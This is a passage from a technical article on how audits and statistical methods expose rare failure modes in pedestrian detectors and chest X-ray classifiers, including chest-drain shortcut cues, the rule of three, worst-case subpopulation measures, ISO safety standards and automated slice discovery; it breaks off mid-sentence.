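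At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with aligned legs than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. The side view is especially important because people crossing the road are typically seen from the side.

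Hidden joints made a larger difference. When something covered a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average than when the joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for arm and shoulder joints and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose.

With nearly 200,000 pedestrians, even a trivial difference passes a significance test. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also reported an effect size called Cohen's h, which does not depend on the number of people:

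$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{\text{MR}_A} - \arcsin\sqrt{\text{MR}_B}\right|$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.16 for leg posture and 0.12 for elbows, so the gaps by posture are real but modest. The average for a hidden knee or ankle was higher, at about 0.55.

To test whether apparent size explained these gaps, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. None of the gaps changed direction. The gap for legs changed by about 0.1 points and the gap for elbows by 0.6. Size is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, although heights still vary widely within each half. The researchers also call the effect of size on the other gaps negligible, but the gap between front and side views changed by 1.2 points, a large change for a gap of 3.0.

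Scarcity does not obviously explain the misses either. People with straight elbows were three times as common in these images as people with bent ones, yet the detectors missed them more often. People seen from behind were the smallest of the three viewing-direction groups, yet the detectors found them most reliably. However, these counts describe the test images, and the detectors were trained on other datasets.

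In one comparison, the researchers did change the training. They tested a general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, before and after 25 further passes through CityPersons. The extra training reduced the effect of a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 3.7 to 7.9 points. The network design and test images stayed the same, so training must account for part of both gaps. The comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible.

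A spurious cue could explain this gap. A person standing still with straight arms and legs together has an outline rather like a post, and a detector that relied on the spread legs of walkers would miss such people more often. But a narrow outline also gives a detector less visual information, which would produce the same gap without any spurious cue.

### The chest drain

An audit of chest X-rays offers a much clearer case of a cue. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse partly or completely. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out. An X-ray with a drain therefore usually shows a patient already diagnosed and treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so software that looks for the condition is most useful when there is no drain.

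*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used type of classifier trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions but not for drains. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. It was only after this that a radiologist labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as having a drain or not.

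The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to one without it:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

The AUC for pneumothorax, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The classifier's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there was none. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already received treatment.

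Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a labelled class contains unlabelled subsets and the model does much worse on some of them. They say a model may do badly on a subset because the subset is rare, has unreliable labels, shows only subtle visible signs, or lacks a spurious cue on which the model relies. Their other examples do not involve spurious cues. A classifier for hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A classifier for limb X-rays did worst on degenerative joint disease, where the original labels had marked only 60% of the cases as abnormal.

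The gap in AUC alone does not prove that the classifier relied on drains. Doctors may be more likely to insert a drain when a pneumothorax is large, and large ones are easier to see. If so, the cases without a drain could have been harder to detect.

### The same test on medical foundation models

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing pneumothoraces of similar size. The researchers tested eight foundation models, which learn general features from very large collections of images so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. Six had learned from medical images and two from general ones. The test data were 2,379 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 2,379 without, all from SIIM-ACR, a public collection in which annotators have outlined each pneumothorax.

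Drains were visible in 74% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. A classifier based only on whether a drain was visible would therefore have an AUC of about 0.81 on these images. The lowest AUC among the eight models was 0.87.

The researchers first used linear probing, keeping each model fixed and training only one final layer to turn the model's features into a diagnosis. They then fine-tuned each model, also adjusting its internal values slightly. For the subgroup test, they took the quarter of pneumothoraces with the smallest volume, 457 with a drain and 138 without, and measured the share that each model found. The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning.

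| Model | AUC, all X-rays | Small pneumothoraces found, with drain | Small pneumothoraces found, without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.964 → 0.965 | 94% → 92% | 48% → 59% |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.877 → 0.879 | 84% → 86% | 50% → 47% |
| CheXagent | 0.954 → 0.958 | 93% → 93% | 52% → 45% |
| MedImageInsights | 0.958 → 0.959 | 97% → 96% | 50% → 72% |
| MedSigLIP | 0.913 → 0.916 | 96% → 96% | 50% → 47% |
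| RAD-DINO | 0.915 → 0.924 | 94% → 94% | 52% → 38% |
| DINOv2 (general) | 0.870 → 0.869 | 84% → 84% | 58% → 50% |
| SigLIP2 (general) | 0.871 → 0.895 | 87% → 94% | 44% → 38% |

Before fine-tuning, the models found 84% to 97% of the small pneumothoraces with a drain and 44% to 58% of those without. Li, Dapamede and colleagues describe the second result as no better than random guessing, which is slightly too harsh. Random guessing that found half of the cases would also raise a false alarm for half of the healthy patients, and models with an AUC above 0.9 probably raise far fewer. Missing half of the untreated patients would still be a serious failure in a hospital.

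Fine-tuning significantly improved the results without a drain for only two models, MedImageInsights and Ark+. The other six each found somewhat fewer cases than before, but these changes were not significant. The numbers are imprecise because each round of testing included only about 28 small pneumothoraces without a drain. For MedImageInsights, the uncertainty range after fine-tuning is 59% to 82%. The study does not establish why these two models improved. The fine-tuning images had the same link between drains and the condition, so training on them did little to penalize use of the cue.

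The overall scores barely reflected these changes. MedImageInsights found 72% of the small pneumothoraces without a drain, up from half, but its AUC rose by only 0.001. SigLIP2 had the largest rise in AUC, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred its fine-tuning, even though it improved detection of small pneumothoraces only in patients who already had a drain.

This study also gives good reason to think that the pneumothoraces without a drain were not simply harder to see. In a separate task, the researchers trained the models to outline each pneumothorax. This training used only X-rays with the condition, so a drain could not help the models decide whether the condition was present. The models did badly on all small pneumothoraces, but after fine-tuning, all eight scored somewhat higher on those without a drain.

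*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) provides further evidence from patients without a pneumothorax. The study used small classifiers attached to successive layers of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and text. For these patients, the classifiers on later layers gave a higher probability of pneumothorax when a drain was visible, although it stayed below 25%. The size of the pneumothorax cannot explain the difference, since these patients had none.

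### Why the drain is a better-established cue

Several findings together suggest that models use the drain as a cue for the disease. The drain is a visible object distinct from the disease, and in the known data it tends to appear with the diagnosis. Models miss the disease more often when the drain is absent, even when the disease is no harder to see, and at least one model gives healthy patients higher scores when the drain is present. The remaining test is to remove the drain from an X-ray digitally and see whether the model's diagnosis changes.

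None of the pedestrian audits has comparable evidence. Apparent size probably explains much of the gap for children. The gap by skin tone nearly disappeared when the researchers revised their results, and nobody has explained the gap between men and women at night. Size does not explain the gaps by leg and elbow posture. Changes in training altered some of the other gaps, but no one has identified a particular feature that misleads the detectors.

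The design of these audits is partly responsible. An X-ray classifier gives every image a score, so researchers can compare the scores of healthy patients with and without a drain. An audit of a pedestrian detector's miss rates includes only real pedestrians. If the detector relied on spread legs, it might also mistake a stepladder for a pedestrian, but the audit would not count that mistake. To look for cues, auditors would have to label the objects that cause false alarms as well as the people the detector misses.

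### Attributes that nobody has labelled

An audit can find a gap only for an attribute that somebody has thought to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing what to label. In schema completion, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them all, so they miss any they don't think of. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. Error auditing needs no list, but the expert has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to form one. Automated searches can suggest subgroups without labels, but a person still has to interpret them.

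For driving data, researchers have mostly chosen attributes from discussions of fairness. Li, Sarro and colleagues selected gender, age and skin tone because these are widely studied and easy to see in street images. An audit limited to such attributes can miss larger gaps. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, warn that in medical imaging, differences between unlabelled groups can be much larger than those between demographic groups. When they grouped images of skin lesions by appearance, the groups matched the patients' sex and age only weakly.

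Choosing images by known risk has a similar limit. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes spending a limited audit budget on images with small pedestrians, hidden pedestrians and crowds. In one set of images selected for audit, the detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians, so the method is good at exposing weaknesses that engineers already expect. However, a person in a yellow coat who is alone, nearby and in full view fits none of these categories.

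Even a well-known cue may remain unlabelled for years. CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to recognise drains. That network reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and the study used only its most confident answers. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) did much the same for the images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had used. Its network was 97.1% accurate on its test set, but the paper warns that the network's unchecked labels may contain errors.

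Clothing labels for driving footage are scarcer still. The closest match is JAAD, a collection of 346 video clips filmed from cars. *It's Not All About Size* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2018) added 16 labels for pedestrian attributes to JAAD and tested seven detection algorithms. The public JAAD labels record whether clothes are light or dark, but not their hue. The MARS-Attribute dataset labels the colour of clothes on the upper and lower body, but its images do not come from cars. No public driving dataset appears to label clothing by hue.

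## How many examples it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a carmaker has annotators label the colour of every pedestrian's clothes in its test images. Whether those labels expose a failure depends on how many people wear each colour. In an invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 20 wear yellow. The detector misses 60% of them and 1% of everybody else.

It therefore misses 12 people in yellow and about 100 others, which gives an overall miss rate of 1.12%. If yellow made no difference, the rate would be 1.00%. To judge a gap of 0.12 percentage points, engineers need to know how much the rate varies by luck. The usual measure is the standard error, which for a miss rate $p$ and $n$ pedestrians is

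$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.10 \text{ percentage points}$$

The gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. Even if yellow did not make the detector less accurate, two test sets of this size from the same streets would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time.

A bigger test set helps slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$. Even if the engineers knew the rate should be exactly 1%, they would need roughly 46,000 pedestrians to have an 80% chance of noticing the excess. They would then know that the rate was slightly too high, but not which pedestrians the detector was missing.

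With the clothing labels, the failure is obvious. A detector that missed 1% of people in yellow would practically never miss 12 out of 20, although that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even five people in yellow would probably have been enough to raise suspicion. At a 60% miss rate, the detector has a 91% chance of missing at least two of them, compared with about one in a thousand at a 1% miss rate. A severe failure can therefore be seen in very few examples if somebody has labelled the right attribute, but showing that a failure is absent takes far more.

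### The rule of three

Suppose the engineers retrain the detector and it now finds all 20 people in yellow. If its true miss rate on such people is $p$, the probability of no misses among $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

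The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 20 people, the rule gives a bound of 15% (the exact figure is 14%), so the retrained detector could still miss one person in eight.

To bring the bound down to 1%, the engineers need about 300 people in yellow and no misses. Only one pedestrian in 500 wears yellow, so a random sample would need about 150,000 pedestrians.

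The test is also hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would detect all 300 people only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. To allow for one miss, the engineers need about 470 people.

Looking directly for people in yellow is much cheaper, because engineers then have to label about 300 pedestrians rather than 150,000. They can record near roadworks, search old footage for yellow patches, or pay people to walk past the car in yellow coats.

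But the calculation assumes that the 300 examples are independent, and 300 consecutive video frames of one road worker provide little more information than a single frame. The bound also holds only for the conditions in the sample. If all 300 people walked past on a sunny afternoon, the bound provides little information about yellow coats in the rain. Someone would also have to suspect that yellow matters before collecting these images.

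### Checking many slices produces false alarms

Engineers who don't know which attribute matters could measure the miss rate in every slice they can think of. Suppose they divide the 10,000 pedestrians into 500 slices of 20, by combinations of clothing colour, weather, posture and so on, and the detector's true miss rate is 1% in every slice. The chance that it misses two or more people in a given slice is about 1.7%, so about eight of the 500 slices will show a miss rate of at least 10% by luck.

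This also distorts the worst-slice error, the error rate on the slice where the model does worst. In this example, the measured worst-slice error would almost certainly be 10% or more, even though the true error rate is the same on every slice, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be the one that chance raised the most.

The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 500 slices allows each slice a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which here means flagging a slice only if it has at least four misses out of 20. Yellow clothing, with 12 misses, would still be flagged. But a slice with a true miss rate of 10%, ten times the average, would reach four misses only 13% of the time, so the corrected test would overlook most failures of that size.

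Small subgroups also cause this problem in real evaluations. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested medical prediction models on subgroups of patients and reports that its estimates were imprecise and that it may have had too little data to detect differences. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that a model's measured performance on real test data can, by chance, be far above or below its true performance on a subgroup.

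It is better to use the first round to identify suspect slices, then collect new examples for each. A slice that looked bad by luck has only a 1.7% chance of showing two or more misses among 20 new people, whereas the yellow slice would almost certainly fail again. The examples must be new because retesting the old images would reproduce the same chance misses.

### The worst group of a given size

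A list of slices can leave out the combination that matters. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) instead choose some attributes $Z$, such as age and time of day, and a minimum group size $\alpha$, such as 5% of the population. They then ask how badly the model does, on average, on the worst group of at least that size that could be formed from those attributes.

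Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on one example, a number that is higher for worse predictions, and let $\mu(Z)$ be the average loss among examples with attributes $Z$. The worst-case performance is

$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[\mu(Z)]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains every subpopulation $Q$ that makes up a share of at least $\alpha$ of the whole population $P$. Formally, $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some $a \ge \alpha$, where $Q'$ is everybody else. There are infinitely many such groups, but nobody has to search through them, because the same quantity equals

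$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The best $\eta$ is the cut-off between the worst share $\alpha$ and the rest, so $W_\alpha$ is the average over that worst share. Investors use the same measure for their largest losses and call it conditional value-at-risk.

Take ten pedestrians with losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.90, and for simplicity treat each of them as a group of one. The average loss is 0.20. For $\alpha = 20\%$, the worst group consists of the last two people, and its average is $(0.50 + 0.90)/2 = 0.70$. The second formula agrees. With $\eta = 0.25$, only those two people exceed the cut-off, by 0.25 and 0.65, so

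$$0.25 + \frac{1}{0.2} \cdot \frac{0.25 + 0.65}{10} = 0.70$$

For $\alpha = 40\%$ the result is 0.45, and for $\alpha = 100\%$ it is the ordinary average. A developer can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest group size at which the model still meets it. For a limit of 0.45, that size is 40%. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better.

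The minimum size also allows a very small slice to go undetected. In the test set of 10,000 pedestrians, let $Z$ be clothing colour, and suppose the engineers know the true miss rate for each colour. People in yellow make up 0.2% of the set, so any group larger than that must include people in other colours, whom the detector rarely misses.

| Minimum group size α | People in the worst group | Of whom in yellow | Worst-case miss rate |
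|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 20 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 12.8% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 20 | 60% |

Li and colleagues use 20% and 5% as examples of a reasonable minimum group size. The 5% comes from the smallest group of older patients in a medical dataset. At either size, this detector would look only slightly worse than its average. With a limit of 2%, it would be correctly certified for every group larger than about 12% of pedestrians, but the certificate would not protect people in yellow.

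Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2% finds the slice, but the result then rests on 20 people. It also requires $Z$ to include colour. If $Z$ records only the time of day, the people in yellow are averaged with everyone else seen by day or by night. Making every pedestrian a group of one, as in the example of ten losses, doesn't help either. The worst 1.12% of the test set would then be the 112 people the detector missed, with a miss rate of 100%, and any detector with the same average miss rate would get the same result.

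Nobody knows $\mu(Z)$ in practice. Li and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from the attributes. They then compute the worst case on the remaining data and correct for errors in the second model. The attributes can even be a whole image or a written description, so engineers would not have to think of colour themselves. But if engineers split the test set in half, the second model would have to learn that colour matters from about ten people in yellow.

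### Triggering conditions

Carmakers can also decide before testing which circumstances to treat as separate slices. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides a vocabulary for this in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers systems that behave dangerously even though they have no fault such as a broken chip or a programming error, for example because they fail to perceive their surroundings correctly. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers such faults.

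ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off such behaviour. In its example, a car brakes on a highway because its automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the underlying weakness is the system's poor perception. The yellow-clothing failure may be almost the reverse, with a detector mistaking a person for a sign so that the car doesn't brake. The yellow coat would then be the triggering condition.

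The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to shrink the area of unknown hazardous scenarios and then argue that the remaining risk is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly but need statistical tests for unknown ones.

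This division matches the two kinds of testing in the invented example. Once engineers suspect that yellow clothing is the problem, they can test the system on 300 people in yellow and measure the miss rate. Until then, they can only sample widely and count failures, which gives them another overall average.

The standard leaves much of that statistical work to the developer. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. One target ISO gives as an example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If a run of 3,000 hours met that target, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that hazardous behaviour occurs at most once in 1,000 hours on roads like those in the test.

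The last condition matters because triggering conditions are not spread evenly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios* points out that they generally depend on the scenario, and that a safety argument must account for this. Yellow clothing, for example, is common at roadworks. If test cars avoid roadworks, engineers will underestimate both how often the car will meet people in yellow and how much risk those people face.

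ISO's definitions and their examples do not mention clothing. A carmaker could list yellow coats as a triggering condition, but it would have to think of them itself.

### Miles driven without a failure

The simplest statistical test is to drive and count the failures. By 2016, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles this test would need, using the formula behind the rule of three with miles in place of pedestrians. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than that takes $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death.

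Real systems fail, so they also calculated the miles needed to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than human drivers' rate. All figures below are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
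| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest of the mileages for deaths and about 500 years to cover the largest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test-driving alone. Robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so the driving times are out of date, but the mileages still follow from the same assumptions.

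Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND and others had relied on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. It also applies only weakly to the two larger figures for deaths, because each assumes nearly 100 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the bell curve only where they expect more than 30.

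The greater weakness for rare cues is that a death rate per mile is also an average. A fleet could meet any of these targets and still fail to detect most people wearing yellow.

### What the newer standard adds on data

ISO 21448 covers many kinds of system, and ISO added guidance specific to AI in December 2024 with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It has a full clause on data, under which developers analyse how a dataset could make the system unsafe, turn the results into requirements, and design and build the dataset to meet them. They then verify and validate the dataset, and maintain it once the system is in use.

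This is the right place to intervene for a detector that has seen too few yellow coats. A developer who identified the gap could require a minimum number of people in high-visibility clothing in both the training and the test data. But according to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI uses vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. Each developer has to make its own argument that its system is safe. Neither the introduction nor the headings of the data clause mention clothing. As of February 2026, ISO has marked the document for revision.

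Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, applied the approach to a detector that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. They argue that nobody can fully specify what a person looks like, so the training data serve as the specification. To structure the data, they listed the conditions in which the detector has to work, including lighting, possible obstructions and walking speeds of up to 1.6 metres per second.

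They do not expect such a list to be complete at the start. If tests show that the detector is sensitive to a condition the developers had thought irrelevant, they add it to the list and repeat the cycle. Clothing colour could be added this way, but only after a test showed that it mattered.

### Choosing test images by risk

A protocol published in August 2026 goes further and turns a list of risks into a set of test images. RISC, short for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, is the method behind the audit set in which a detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, first asked a language model for conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, and then cut its list down by hand. Each remaining slice received a weight according to

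$$w \propto \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{overreliance}}{\text{detectability}}$$

Severity is the harm that a miss could cause, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in traffic. Overreliance is the danger that a good average makes people trust the system too much, and detectability is lower for conditions that are harder for the detector. The weights are engineering judgements, not measurements. The prototype used six slices:

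| Slice | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to or behind a vehicle | 0.23 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 |
| Glare or backlight | 0.11 |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 |

A seventh slice, for people at crosswalks, was left out because the prototype could not reliably recognise it. None of the seven slices concerns clothing.

Simple rules assign images to slices. For example, an image counts as dark if its average brightness is low, and as crowded if the detector reports many people. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, so one with a small pedestrian near a parked car scores 0.15 + 0.23 = 0.38. Hüger scored 1,000 images from a public driving dataset and selected the 200 highest-scoring ones. In 98.5% of these, a small general-purpose detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0%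 of 200 images chosen at random.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is. An image counts as a success only if it belongs to at least one risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random selection could therefore be expected to score at most about 37%, however many pedestrians the detector missed. The random sample's score of 34.0% implies that the detector missed somebody in roughly nine out of ten of the risky images in that sample. Risk scoring was efficient at finding risky images, but only slightly better than random selection at picking the ones that contained a miss.

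The detector missed a larger share of pedestrians in the random images (95.5%) than in the selected ones (87.3%). This is partly because the selection rules use the detector's own output to find small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles, so they favour images in which it has detected someone.

Hüger also proposes that developers state which slices have too few examples when they report their results. In the prototype, only two of the 1,000 images counted as night scenes and three as glare, too few to support any conclusion about either. The protocol does not set a minimum number of examples, but developers could use the rule of three to calculate one for each slice.

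The selection relies on the detector's own output, so it can also miss people who belong in a listed slice. If the detector completely misses a person in a yellow coat beside a parked car, in clear daylight with nobody else around, the image gets a risk score of zero and goes to the bottom of the ranking.

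## Automated searches for failing slices

A risk list such as Hüger's covers only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Slice discovery searches automatically for slices with high error that nobody has labelled in advance. Engineers supply test images, the correct labels and the model's predictions, and the search returns groups of images for them to inspect.

For a group to be useful, the model must do badly on it, and its members must share something that a person can recognise. A search for similarity alone would return groups such as "night scenes" whether or not the model fails on them. Methods differ mainly in how they define similarity. Some use recorded attributes, some use distances between embeddings, and newer ones use descriptions written by language models.

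### Combinations of recorded attributes

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, which searches tabular data for failing slices. It defines a slice by a combination of attribute values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". To use it on images, engineers first need a record of each image's attributes, such as weather and clothing colour.

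Slice Finder compares the average loss $\psi$ in a slice $S$ with the average loss in the rest of the data, $S'$, and divides the difference by the spread of the individual losses:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\psi(S) - \psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

An effect size $\phi$ of 1 means that the two groups differ by one standard deviation. Because each slice is compared with the rest of the data, a slice with a lower loss can have a larger effect size. In one example, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its loss was 0.45 for people in professional occupations and 0.41 for men, yet the effect size was 0.18 for professionals and 0.28 for men. The effect size was larger for men because they were compared with women, whose loss was only 0.22.

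The search starts with every slice defined by a single attribute value. It sets aside those whose effect size is below a chosen threshold and runs a significance test on the others, starting with the largest. It reports the slices that pass and does not divide them further, so an engineer sees "night" once instead of a dozen narrower slices such as "night and rain". It then adds a second attribute value to each slice it did not report and repeats the tests. However, a reported slice can contain a much worse one. If the search reports "at roadworks", it never tests "at roadworks and in yellow", although it still tests "in yellow" on its own.

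Slice Finder limits false alarms with a procedure called α-investing, because the Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance. The procedure starts with a budget of false-alarm probability. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds some back. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a fraction α of the expected number of all discoveries. Chung and colleagues chose an aggressive version that uses the whole budget on each test, because they expect the large slices, which are tested first, to be real discoveries. A non-significant result early on can therefore leave little budget for testing a small slice later.

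The method was tested on failing slices planted by picking random combinations of attributes and flipping half of the labels in each. The search recovered the planted slices more accurately than a decision tree or ordinary clustering did. A decision tree splits the data into parts that don't overlap, so it can find at most one of two overlapping slices.

Street datasets don't record the color of people's clothes. If they did, an automated search would easily find the yellow slice. In the invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, where the detector misses 12 of the 20 people in yellow and 1% of everyone else, the effect size is about 1.7, and 1.3 is very large by the usual convention.

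### Regions of an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image, and similar images have embeddings that are close together. A search can look for regions of the embedding space where errors are concentrated, without needing any recorded attributes.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, took the embedding from the last hidden layer of the model under test. Their method places a "spotlight" with centre $\mu$ and gives each image $x_i$ a weight that falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge:

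$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \|x_i - \mu\|^2,\ 0\right)$$

It then adjusts the centre and the width (through $\tau$) to maximise the weighted average loss, on condition that the weights add up to at least a minimum size $S$:

$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau} \ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

The search begins with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and narrows it gradually. The spotlight has a minimum size because it could otherwise shrink to a single mistake. Once the search has found one region, it reduces the losses there and looks for the next.

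On a model that classified faces by gender, the first three spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. The next two contained mostly Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses shared no such theme. Results on chest X-rays were less clear. d'Eon and colleagues found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both kinds were also easy to spot among the images with the highest losses.

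They also noted that a spotlight can miss errors caused by a spurious cue. If a bird classifier has learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds, its embedding mostly represents backgrounds, so a spotlight can't separate the birds.

Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by taking its embedding from a separate vision-language model, CLIP. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clouds, one for each slice. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, give a version that leaves out the true labels. With these restored, Domino looks for the clouds that maximise

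$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. Each slice $S_j$ has a size, a position in the embedding space and its own typical labels and predictions. Images fit well in the same slice if they look alike and have similar labels and predictions. The exponent γ sets how much the similarity in labels and predictions counts.

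Suppose a missed pedestrian could belong to one of two slices of equal size. The pedestrian's embedding fits slice A twenty times better than slice B, but the detector misses 5% of the people in A and 60% of those in B. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, and the probability that the pedestrian belongs to B is about 5%. It rises to 38% with γ = 1 and 88% with γ = 2. A higher γ groups more of the errors together, but the grouped errors may look less alike.

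Domino can also name a slice, because CLIP places images and matching phrases close together in one space. *CASPER* (2026) outlines this step for a mixture model of the same design. The method takes a large list of candidate phrases, converts them into embeddings and picks those most similar to the embedding that represents the slice. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

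$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The name can only be as specific as the phrases on the list. It also describes what CLIP represents in the images, which may differ from what caused the errors.

### Attributes from language and vision-language models

Gannamaneni and colleagues also searched over attributes, but used CLIP to assign them. They cropped the image to each pedestrian, and CLIP chose between descriptions such as "bright-coloured" and "dark-coloured" clothing. They then ran SliceLine, a search similar to Slice Finder, over the resulting tags. The attributes came from work on safety requirements for automated driving, so every slice has a readable description from the start.

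CLIP's tags contain mistakes, which usually make a failing slice look better than it is by mixing in people from outside it. The researchers corrected for this with the precision of each tag, the share that their hand checks found right. If $e_C$ is the error among people with a tag, $e_{\neg C}$ the error among the others, and $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ the precision of the two tags, the corrected error is

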